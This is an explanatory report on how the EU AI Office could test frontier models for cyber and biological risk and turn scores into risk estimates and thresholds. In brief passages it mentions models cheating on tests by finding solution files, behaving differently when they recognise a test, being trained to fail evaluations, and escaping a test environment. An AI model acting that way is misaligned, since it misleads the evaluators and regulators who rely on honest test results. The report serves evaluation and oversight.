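With ten runs per model, the number AISI used for The Last Ones, results depend heavily on chance. If a model's true success rate is 45%, two teams that each run it ten times will get results at least three successes apart about a quarter of the time. The improvement between the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, from three complete attacks in ten runs to six, could therefore be chance. About 96 runs would reduce the margin of error to 10 percentage points. At $85 a run, that would cost roughly $8,000, which is cheap for evidence that might lead a regulator to take a product off the market.

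The procedure must also specify whether one success in several attempts is enough. A model that succeeds 20% of the time on a task has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, which is the relevant figure for a gang that can run five copies in parallel.

During elicitation, testers should adjust prompts and tools on one set of tasks and report the score on another. NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of tasks for the adjustments. With 60 tasks, this would leave about 15 for the score, and a score near 50% would have a margin of error of 25 percentage points. The network calls this split a rule of thumb, so the AI Office could instead use the 20 public tasks for adjustments and all 40 private ones for the score, which would reduce the margin to about 15 points. Testers should first change the details of the public tasks, in case the model has memorized the solutions.

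Refusals can change a score as much as elicitation does. If a model solves 50 of 100 tasks, refuses 20 and fails 30, its score is 50% if testers count refusals as failures, 62.5% if they leave them out, and 70% if they count them as successes. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that OpenAI chose the last rule for GPT-6 Astra. That rule is cautious, but a company that counts refusals as failures will report a lower score for an equally capable model.

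Reading transcripts takes time, but it catches errors that total scores don't show. A model may find a solution file that someone left in the test environment, or search for the answers online. It may also remark that it seems to be in a test, so it might behave differently elsewhere. NAAIMES recommends using language models to scan large numbers of transcripts and having people check a sample of the results.

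### When a larger budget changes the verdict

On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the computing budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each would add about 5.4 points.

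Suppose the AI Office has set a threshold of 20%. The model would cross it at about 14 million tokens. Testers who stopped at 10 million would measure about 17% and clear the model, while those who stopped at 20 million would measure about 23% and require action. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a real case of this kind, in which no model completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens.

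McFadyen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report results across a range of budgets and to compare models at the same ones. Irregular also suggests calculating the cost per success, meaning the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Here is an illustrative case:

| Average cost per attempt | Successes in 100 attempts | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 2 | $250 |
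| $50 | 40 | $125 |
| $500 | 50 | $1,000 |

Going from about $50 to $500 produces ten more successes for $45,000, or $4,500 each. A gang that expects to earn more than that from a break-in would pay it, so the regulator should use the cheapest point, near $50, only to plan its own trial runs.

### One procedure for different models

A uniform procedure can keep poor methods in use. If it is written in 2026, contractors may still be using that year's prompts and tools long after attackers have found better ones. A common harness can also suit some models better than others. If its designers tried it out mainly on one company's models, another company's models may get the command format wrong and appear harmless as a result.

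NAAIMES deals with the second problem by separating how models produce answers from how testers mark them. Testers should always mark answers the same way. Prompts and settings can differ between models if the aim is to measure each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its abilities.

The AI Office could combine a fixed core test with free-form testing. Testers would first run every model with the same harness and prompts, then spend ten days on each model trying to improve its performance by any means the gang could afford. Suppose model A scores 40% on the core test and 45% after free-form work, while model B goes from 30% to 60%. The gang would get further with B because it would adapt its tools to its model, even though A looks more dangerous on the core test alone.

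The free-form result should therefore carry more weight in a decision about one model. The core is better for tracking progress over time, and can help show whether a high score came from an unusually skilled team. The AI Office would treat companies alike by fixing the time and money spent on each model and letting the methods vary.

Companies already use free-form testing. For GPT-5, OpenAI had outside teams use their own methods to test for risks such as offensive hacking, in addition to the tests under its safety framework.

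### Three levels of access

Evaluators can only use methods that their access to the model allows. The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access without defining it in detail. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each including everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | What evaluators can conclude |
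|---|---|---|---|
| 1, black box | Sending requests and reading answers and written reasoning, including from versions without safety training or filters | System prompt, topics in the training data, details of safeguards, brief statements about the company's own tests | The model can do whatever it did in the test. A failure is weak evidence that it can't |
| 2, grey box | Training the model further on their own data, seeing the probability of each word, seeing how filters respond | How the company ran its own tests, and the model's settings | A more reliable estimate of the most the model can do, and of how well safeguards resist attack |
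| 3, white box | Inspecting and changing the model's internal calculations, training it with their own objectives | Detailed breakdown of training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | Stronger evidence on hidden capabilities, and on whether the company's reported results are right |

With the word probabilities at level 2, evaluators can calculate how likely a correct answer is without asking the same question hundreds of times. Further training matters most for models that users can also retrain. If a model has open weights, the ransomware gang could train it on examples of attacks, so a test at level 1 would underestimate what the gang could do with it. If the gang can only reach a model through a website, level 1 covers most of what the gang could try.

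Level 3 is useful if the AI Office suspects that a provider has trained its model to fail the test. Even then, finding no hidden capability doesn't prove that none exists. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model.

The levels differ less in time than the paper suggests. Levels 1 and 2 both provide at least 20 business days, the period given in the Code as appropriate for most evaluations, although the paper attributes the weakness of level 1 partly to a lack of time. Some evaluators have had less time in practice, such as those who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. They had about a week, which is hardly enough to adapt a test to a new model and rerun whatever goes wrong.

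### Who may evaluate

The AI Office is developing a system to score the qualifications and independence of external evaluators. It discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and published the outcome that October in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators should know the field, have the skills to run the tests, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants broadly welcomed the proposal but raised concerns, and the AI Office says its views may change.

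The financial criterion may be the hardest to meet. Few organisations can test the most capable models, and some earn money from the companies they evaluate. The European Commission limited the discussion to evaluators whom providers engage, excluding the experts it may appoint for its own evaluations. A lower standard for those experts would be hard to defend, since their results could lead to a restriction.

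A newer approach is to embed evaluators in the company, which the European Commission defines as giving independent evaluators employee-like access to internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Evaluators usually test the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch dangers that arise during development, and that it misses risks that depend on a company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo Research sells embedded evaluation, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing is sound because a model can break out of a company's test environment and do damage before it is released.

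The AI Office has no rules for embedded evaluators yet. In November 2026 it called for proposals for an online workshop in January 2027. It wants advice on evaluators' qualifications, access to models that companies use only internally, how long evaluators should stay, and who settles disputes over scope. It also asks on what grounds a company may redact or delay a report, and whether the report should state if the missing material affects its conclusions.

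### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's publications but can require redactions.

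OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each working within an agreed scope: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control, under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

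The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research has the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but also concludes that the pilot falls short of the promise.

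When METR studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers know this only because METR had negotiated the right to tell them. In an earlier exercise with four companies, the redactions removed almost nothing important to METR's conclusions, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so the terms of such an agreement don't determine how much a company will remove.

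METR could also disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A regulator would want to know about such a disagreement before the company decides what to do.

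Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep information from other AI developers. That is a fair reason to keep evidence out of a public report, but a weak one for keeping it from the AI Office, which doesn't build competing models. The Office could ask for the full version under a duty of confidentiality. It would still need its own standard tests, because embedded evaluators study different questions under different agreements at each company, and the Office can't easily use their findings to treat companies equally.

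### A common reporting template

Evaluators can follow the same procedure and still report results that can't be compared. In October 2026, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found this problem in biological evaluations, where methods, baselines and reporting formats differ between providers. One of its nine recommendations is to report uplift in a standard format.

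Suppose a study finds that 10% of beginners complete a harmless laboratory task without help, 20% with a search engine, and 30% with a model. With these results, one company could report that its model triples the success rate, another that it raises the rate by half, and a third that it adds 10 percentage points. All three would be correct. A standard format would require companies to report the number of people and successes in each group, the help each group had, and the time allowed. The AI Office could then calculate uplift in the same way for every model.

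GovAI also wants providers to link capability thresholds to named responses, report how well safeguards work, and evaluate models in trusted access programmes, where selected users get fewer restrictions. Providers have mostly tested the standard public version, although a vetted laboratory may have access to much more. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (Sudarshan and Righetti, 2026) notes that safeguards are also hard to compare because nobody has agreed how to judge them. GovAI is a subcontractor in the CBRN consortium, so it may well influence the official template.

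The AI Office can build on STREAM, a standard for reporting evaluations in AI companies' model reports, which McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025. It is meant to let outsiders judge how rigorous a test was. STREAM began with chemical and biological benchmarks and includes a template that companies can fill in. Charnock and colleagues consider such templates a way to describe tests more thoroughly without publishing dangerous details. A company can fill in every field for a poor test, but readers will then have a better chance of noticing its flaws.

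A regulator could extend such a template to cover its own decisions:

| Field | What it lets the regulator check |
|---|---|
| Risk scenario, step and claim | Whether the test bears on the risk in question |
| Model version, host and safeguards | Whether the testers used the model that people can get |
| Number and origin of tasks, with samples | Whether the tasks are realistic, and whether the model may have seen them |
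| Harness, tools, settings tried and rejected | Whether the elicitation effort matched the attacker's |
| Results at each budget | Whether performance was still rising when the test stopped |
| Attempts and successes per task, with margins of error | Whether a difference between models could be chance |
| Grading rule, treatment of refusals, agreement with human markers | How far the score depends on the marking |
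| Results of the comparison group | How much the model adds to what people can do without it |
| Cheating, faults and signs that the model recognised the test | Whether testers should repeat some runs |
| Access, time, payments to evaluators, redactions | How much weight the findings deserve |
| Rule for interpreting the result, with its date | Whether someone moved the threshold after seeing the score |

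Some of these fields contain judgements that look like technical details. Martino Lena gives the example of OpenAI's treatment of refusals, which reflects a preference for overestimating a capability over missing it. She doubts that regulators can set fixed safety standards while the technology is changing so fast, and proposes a public list of the points at which providers make such choices. Each provider would explain what it chose and why. The template could do part of this with an extra line under each field, where evaluators name the main alternative they rejected and estimate how it would have changed the result.

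### Protecting test items and dangerous results

Transcripts need as much protection as the private tasks because they contain the questions and, if the run succeeded, a solution. A model with internet access can leak a question by typing it into a search engine, so testers should cut the connection unless the task requires it. In hacking tests, this also reduces the risk that a model attacks a real company.

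Embedded evaluators who work on the company's equipment, as METR does at Anthropic, shouldn't bring the AI Office's private tasks with them. A NIST programme avoids this problem by testing volunteered AI models on unseen data in its own closed environment. To do the same for the largest commercial models, the AI Office would need powerful and very secure computers, and providers may be reluctant to hand over the weights.

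The results may be more dangerous than the test questions. In biology, a detailed transcript could help someone past a stage where attackers usually fail, and a list of the prompts that defeated a model's safeguards would help anyone who wanted to misuse the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, access only to the files each person's role requires, records of who opened which files, and reading rooms on the company's premises.

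The AI Office could divide each report into three parts. The public part would give the procedure, the overall scores with margins of error, and a statement of what has been left out. A confidential part, for the Office and the provider, would give the results for each task but not the private questions. The third part, the most dangerous transcripts, would stay in a secure room, where a few cleared specialists could check the marking. If a test uncovers an unknown flaw in real software, the evaluators should tell its maker at once, without waiting for the report.

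## Converting scores into estimates of risk

Suppose a model solves 24 of the 40 private tasks on breaking into a firm's network. The AI Office has a score of 60% and a report on how the testers got it, but it doesn't know whether gangs with this model would extort money from ten more firms a year or from a thousand. The score can't be used to estimate risk until someone connects it to a quantity in the risk model, such as a gang's probability of breaking into a firm's network.

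The Office can't enter 60% as that probability, because the score is a share of selected tasks, while SaferAI's baseline for this step is a share of real firms. The baseline, which assumes no AI, also happens to be 60%, so entering the score would make the model seem to add nothing. Nobody has records of attacks sorted by the attackers' benchmark scores, so SaferAI relies on expert elicitation, a structured way to get numerical estimates from people who know the field.

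### One question at about five levels

Murray and colleagues ask experts how likely a given step is to succeed if the gang has full access to an AI model and a particular task is the hardest one the model can solve. This means the model succeeds at that task more than nine times out of ten, also solves the easier tasks, and usually fails the harder ones. The experts should consider what else such a model could probably do, since few gangs will need to solve that exact task.

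The experts give an estimate for each of about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the modellers draw a curve through the estimates. In an invented example, a gang gets into a network 60% of the time without AI. With a model that can solve only the first task, the figure is 61%. It rises to 64% with a model that can also solve the second task, 70% with the third, 78% with the fourth and 85% with the fifth. For a new model that solves the third task but not the fourth, the modellers use 70% as their estimate.

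Once the curve exists, testers can place any new model on it without asking the experts again. A regulator can also fix the curve before it knows whose model will score badly. But models don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench, so Murray and colleagues had to decide which single task best represented that result. In the invented example, choosing the fourth task instead of the third would add eight percentage points to the estimate.

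Experts answer similar questions about the number of gangs, the attempts each one makes and the harm each successful attempt causes. The team skips steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time, because AI can add little there.

### Estimate, discuss, estimate again

The experts follow a protocol called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It is a variant of the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s.

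Each expert first studies the evidence alone and writes down a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. They record their confidence because two experts can give the same range, such as 50% to 70%, when one is nearly certain of it and the other thinks it is as likely to be wrong as right. The experts then compare their estimates and reasons, with experienced forecasters asking questions. They don't have to agree, because the discussion is for sharing evidence and finding misunderstandings, such as one expert imagining a firm with security staff at night and another a firm without. Afterwards each expert revises their estimates alone, and the modellers combine them mathematically.

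### The Cybench pilot

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this on one step of one attack. In the scenario, a criminal group has used a targeted email to get into a large American company and now has to develop and deploy malware there. Forecasters in another study had put the chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts saw five Cybench puzzles, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve.

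The team invited twenty experts and eleven accepted, but some dropped out before or during the two-hour online workshop. The experts worked in two groups and had 15 minutes per puzzle. The published table has estimates from seven experts for the two easiest puzzles and from five for the other three.

The team concluded that the AI models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. The best models had reached about 93% on Cybench by July 2026, so the higher range now roughly applies to existing models.

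That range is wide because the two groups disagreed. For the hardest puzzle, the three experts in one group gave 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two in the other group both gave 38%. The average is 58%, which is far from anyone's estimate. The first group reasoned that many gangs lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a lot. The second replied that real malware development is messier than the puzzles. A regulator who saw only the average would not know that the groups disagreed about whether the benchmark resembles the crime, which more puzzles of the same kind would not settle.

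The discussions had mixed effects. One expert lowered their estimate for the easiest puzzle from 75% to 30% after talking to the group, which looks like a corrected misunderstanding. The team later excluded two experts who had misread the question. Another expert went from 40% to 55% on the fourth puzzle, moving closer to two colleagues who both ended at 60%. Their arguments may have been good, but with groups this small, the result may depend on who is in each group. The AI Office could have its contractors run several separate groups and report each one's estimates.

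Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate with every puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Researchers could easily shuffle the puzzles instead.

### From steps to dollars

Once the modellers have an estimate for each part, they can multiply the number of actors, attempts per actor, probability of success and harm per success to get the expected harm. The probability of success is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ if every step has to succeed, and 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ) if any one of several independent routes is enough.

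All the figures in this example are invented. Ten gangs each attack 100 firms a year, which makes 1,000 attempts. An attack has five steps, with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, and a successful attack costs the victim $200,000. The product of the five probabilities is 0.1008, so about 101 attacks succeed and the expected harm is $20.2 million a year.

Until now, the gangs have broken in through unpatched software, which works half the time. Now they get an AI model that writes deceptive emails, giving them a second, independent way in that works 30% of the time. The probability that the first step succeeds rises from 0.5 to 1 − (0.5 × 0.7), or 0.65, and the expected harm rises to $26.2 million.

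Suppose instead that the model doesn't make the gangs better at any step but saves them time, so they attempt 50% more attacks. The harm is then $30.2 million.

| Invented case | Attempts | Probability of success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 | 10.1% | $20.2 million |
| First step rises from 0.5 to 0.65 | 1,000 | 13.1% | $26.2 million |
| 50% more attempts | 1,500 | 10.1% | $30.2 million |
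| Both changes | 1,500 | 13.1% | $39.3 million |

In this example, the time saved adds $10 million in damage and the new skill adds $6 million, so a test that recorded only successes would not measure the larger effect. Together they add $19 million, more than their sum, because the two effects multiply. A 30% improvement would do the same harm at any step in the chain.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

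A figure of $26.2 million looks much more certain than the guesses it is based on, so Murray and colleagues replace each guess with a probability distribution.

For probabilities, the modellers use the Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. Its height at p is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α + β). The modellers choose α and β to match the expert's best guess and range. If both are 8, the mean is 50% and the true value has a 90% chance of lying between about 30% and 70%. If both are 80, the mean is still 50%, but the 90% range narrows to about 44–56%.

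Quantities such as dollars have no natural upper limit, so the team uses the PERT distribution, a Beta curve stretched between a minimum a and a maximum b, with its peak at the most likely value m. Its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. Suppose a successful attack costs at least $50,000, most likely $150,000 and at most $550,000. The mean is then $200,000, the figure in the example above. A modeller who used the most likely cost instead would underestimate the total harm by a quarter. This mistake is easy to make because experts asked for a best guess tend to report the most likely value.

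The last stage is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's distributions, calculates the expected annual harm and records it. It repeats this thousands of times. If the result exceeds $50 million in 900 of 10,000 rounds, the modellers can report a 9% probability that the expected annual harm exceeds that amount.

Each round uses only one expert's distributions because an expert who thinks gangs are very capable will probably give high values throughout. If a round mixed distributions from different experts, high and low values would partly cancel out, and the final range would be too narrow.

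The result describes uncertainty about the average year, and losses in any actual year vary more. Even if every input in the invented example were exactly right, the number of successful attacks in a year would usually fall between about 82 and 120.

### Results for nine cyber scenarios

Murray and colleagues ran this calculation for their nine cyber scenarios, once with the best AI models of late 2025 and once with a hypothetical model that solves every task in Cybench and BountyBench. Compared with the baseline, the models of late 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing by amateurs, and the hypothetical model increased it further.

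AI helped most with getting into the network, running the attackers' programs and doing the final damage, though this varied a lot. No single part of the formula explained the increase in every case. The estimates gave little sign that AI would let ransomware gangs move on to larger companies, but they did point towards larger targets for sabotage of infrastructure.

The estimated risk fell in two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies. One reason the estimators gave in their notes is that current AI tools can mislead attackers or slow them down. This is possible, but a first-rate spy agency would presumably stop using a tool that hindered its work.

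The other reason is that an estimator can raise the most likely value and still lower the mean by narrowing the range. Suppose the baseline for harm is the PERT distribution above, with a minimum of $50,000, a peak at $150,000 and a maximum of $550,000. An estimator who considers the effect of AI raises the most likely value to $160,000 but gives a range of only $100,000 to $220,000. The mean falls from $200,000 to $160,000, although the estimator expected harm to rise. Murray and colleagues found this pattern in their results, so the two falls are poor evidence that AI makes these attacks less dangerous. The pattern may also have hidden some of the increase in the other scenarios.

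Human experts estimated the effect of AI only for ransomware against small firms. The other estimates were generated by Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulating five different experts, and reviewed by one human. The main result therefore depends largely on one language model's estimates of how much language models can help criminals. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

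### Language models in place of experts

The researchers turned to a language model because they couldn't find enough experts. The work requires knowledge of both AI and cyber security, and nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment* estimates that one scenario requires $10,000 and eight weeks. That is much less money than the €120,000 for a one-day uplift study, but eight weeks is a long time when new models appear every month or two. Experts who understand both AI and biology are probably even scarcer.

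In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the estimates are multiplied together. If the simulated estimates of actors, attempts and harm are each half the human figure, the total is one eighth as large, even if every probability is the same. In some cases, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated one.

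The humans also became less certain as the imagined AI became more capable, which is sensible. The simulated experts did not, and at times they assigned a lower risk to a model that could solve more tasks. Humans made odd errors too; for example, one gave an estimate a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Nobody knows which panel's estimates were more accurate.

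SaferAI also checked whether its simulated experts were consistent. Murray and colleagues gave them the same AI models' results on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, and the resulting estimates of uplift were always within 3.6 percentage points of each other. This shows that the choice of benchmark made little difference, but the estimates could still be wrong, since an estimator that underestimates criminals will do so with either benchmark. An estimator that always stayed close to the baseline would also give consistent estimates. A difference of 3.6 points is also not very small, given that the experts in the Cybench pilot put the whole effect of the models of the time at 5 to 10 points.

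To test accuracy, researchers need questions with known answers. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, had simulated panels predict an AI agent's score on a benchmark, given the scores of other agents. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the predictions were off by about 4 to 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the other agents' average score. Hiding the names of the agents and benchmarks removed most of the accuracy, so the panels were evidently using real knowledge about AI models.

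But predicting one benchmark score from others is much easier than predicting what a gang will achieve. The panels were also overconfident. Their plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated the Cybench pilot. GPT-5.1's estimates were on average 5 points from those of the more worried human group, while the two human groups were 16.6 points apart. This agreement is limited evidence that GPT-5.1's estimates are accurate, because the human groups disagreed and the more worried one may be wrong.

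Their most useful finding came from the ransomware scenario, where the simulated experts gave ransoms well below the human estimates. Their written reasoning showed that most had multiplied two figures from the briefing, a 30% chance that a firm pays and an average payment of $550,000, although the question was only about the payment. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and reran the simulation, which would have taken weeks with a human panel, and GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median at every level.

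The researchers looked for an ambiguity because the answers differed from the humans', so they would have missed an equally ambiguous question that happened to produce matching answers. Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's cyber study, so the two projects aren't fully independent.

A regulator that uses simulated expert panels should build them from several companies' models. Lorenz and Fritz found that different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by only 0.5 after discussion. The same persona on different models still differed by 4.4 points after discussion. Estimates from five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert's view than to five experts' views. Using several models would also keep the AI Office from relying on a provider's own model to judge that provider's risk.

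### Where the calculation can go wrong

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is safe only if experts estimate each one assuming the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose half of all gangs are skilled and get through any step 80% of the time, while the other half get through 20% of the time. The average is 50%, so an expert might enter 50% for each of two steps, which gives 25% for both. The correct answer is 34%, because skilled gangs get through both steps 64% of the time and the others 4%. Most gangs that reach the second step are skilled, so the probability of passing it is 68%. Murray and colleagues ask for each probability assuming the previous step succeeded, but experts have to remember this for every estimate.

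The formula also leaves out how people react. In the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a critic pointed out that the number of attacks could rise sharply if they became more profitable, and that firms would spend more on defence if they were losing a lot of money. In the invented example, if the 30% rise in the success rate attracts 30% more attempts, the harm becomes $34.1 million instead of $26.2 million. If firms then improve their backups and the last step falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the harm drops to $22.7 million, not far above where it started. SaferAI agrees that the biggest drawback of its risk models for now is probably that they are static. Modelling the reactions would require still more estimates from the same few experts.

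Routes missing from the risk model can matter just as much. If gangs have a 5% chance of succeeding by such a route, the expected harm without AI is $29.2 million rather than $20.2 million, a correction larger than the AI model's entire effect on the first step. But the omitted route also raises the expected harm with AI, from $26.2 million to $34.9 million, so the harm that AI adds changes little, from $6.0 million to $5.7 million. Omissions therefore distort the estimate of total harm much more than the estimate of the harm that AI adds, unless AI makes the omitted route easier. In that case, both estimates will be too low.

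Rare, extreme losses cause the largest errors. Suppose that one successful attack in 1,000 spreads uncontrollably to other companies and costs $500 million. The average harm per success rises from $200,000 to about $700,000, and the expected annual harm rises from $20.2 million to $70.5 million. Such an attack would happen in only about one year in ten, so the original estimate would look accurate in most years. Experts who think about a typical ransomware case will hardly account for such attacks.

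Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such losses separately. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* does this for self-spreading programs like WannaCry and NotPetya, which destroyed data around the world. It identifies a rare type of software exploit as the main bottleneck, so a regulator could directly test a model's ability to develop one.

Actual losses are little help in checking any of these estimates. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* estimates the damage at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI increased the damage by a fifth, or $100 billion, the change would be too small to detect given that uncertainty. Records of particular steps or types of attack are more promising. For example, SaferAI's ransomware model predicts a rise in attacks per gang that security companies should be able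 to see.

### Asking for the total directly

The same critic suggested the simpler method of describing an AI model to experts in detail and asking how much annual damage they expect. The experts could then allow for reactions, defences and anything else the formula omits. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that older research on elicitation supports splitting a problem up. A single total also doesn't show which step the risk comes from. The critic countered that if experts agree on the parts but not on the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and a risk model built by the organisers hides that disagreement.

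Both have a point, and SaferAI concedes that it doesn't know whether the better answers to narrow questions still produce a better overall estimate once they are multiplied together. It would like to use both methods and compare the results. The AI Office could do this with fairly little extra work by asking its experts the broad question before showing them the narrow ones.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters to estimate the overall risk of a human-caused epidemic. The median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI models reached several capabilities. One of these capabilities was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median respondent expected models to do this only after 2030, but the researchers found that they already had.

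That error was about AI progress, and the same people may be better judges of epidemics, but it is still a reason to treat the fivefold increase with caution. The survey's total alone also doesn't show which stage of an attack the experts thought AI would make easier.

Another way to reduce the guesswork is to start from better evidence than a benchmark score. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* starts from the number of science graduates who could complete a difficult stage with AI's help. It then uses past cases and expert estimates to convert an increase in that number into a change in risk. An uplift study can measure something close to that number, so experts don't have to guess what a test score means for people's abilities, though they still have to judge how many of those people would attempt an attack.

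### Bands instead of exact figures

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, doubt that anyone should give exact probabilities for events with little or no history. They sort likelihood and severity into broad bands, each covering about a factor of ten. An assessor might put the likelihood of a scenario between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and would record the reasons and assumptions behind that choice. They prefer rough estimates of many kinds of risk to precise estimates of a few.

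The invented ransomware example gives them some support. The expected harm ranged from $20.2 million to $70.5 million depending on the assumptions, always within the band from $10 million to $100 million. It stayed there despite a missing route, the reactions of gangs and firms, and an extreme loss that more than tripled the estimate. The two groups in the Cybench pilot, at 38% and about 72%, would also share a band.

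The bands can be too coarse for a regulator, though. A model that doubled ransomware harm from $20 million to $40 million would stay in the same band, while one that raised it from $9 million to $11 million would move up. Bands also don't remove every disagreement, because SaferAI's human and simulated panels sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

Bands also work badly as inputs. Wisakanto and colleagues multiply three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. If each is between 1% and 10%, the product could be from one in a million to one in a thousand.

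For ransomware, contractors could calculate with full distributions and use bands only to report the result. Without AI, they might estimate a 15% chance that annual harm is below $10 million, a 70% chance that it is between $10 million and $100 million, and a 15% chance that it is higher. With the AI model, the estimates might be 10%, 65% and 25%. The middle band is still the most likely, but the AI Office can see that the chance of harm above $100 million has risen by ten percentage points. For biological attacks, even the baseline is a guess, so experts may be able to justify only a band for the whole scenario.

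## Setting thresholds for action

In the last section's invented example, an AI model added about $19 million a year to the harm from ransomware. The AI Office would still have to decide whether that is too much. It could set a limit on the estimated harm, or on the test score used to calculate it.

### Limits on risk and limits on capability

A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. US aviation rules, for example, allow failures that would prevent a safe landing at most once in a billion flight hours. A capability threshold limits what a model can do, such as taking over a company network in 20% of attempts.

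*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Risk thresholds are better in principle, because society wants to limit harm. But risk estimates are still too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision, and capabilities are much easier to measure.

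Suppose ransomware gangs cause $20 million of harm a year without AI. In the experts' invented curve from the last section, gangs get into a network 60% of the time without AI, 70% with a model that can solve the third of five tasks, and 78% with one that can solve the fourth. If nothing else changes, harm rises in proportion, to $23.3 million and $26 million. With a limit of $5 million on added harm, the capability threshold belongs at the fourth task. If the model also lets gangs attack more often, the threshold belongs lower.

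Koessler and colleagues think such a calculation should inform the threshold but not determine it. A regulator might leave a threshold where it is because the capability has large benefits, or because it distrusts the estimate. Koessler and colleagues would use training compute, which the EU uses as its legal trigger, only to identify models that deserve closer examination.

Other industries disagree about how high a limit should be. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable annual probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The limit also depends on how many risks it covers. US regulators replaced separate limits for three dangers of a rocket launch, each about 30 in a million, with a single limit of 100 in a million. Similarly, the limit for one ransomware scenario should be a small fraction of the limit for all cyber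 attacks.

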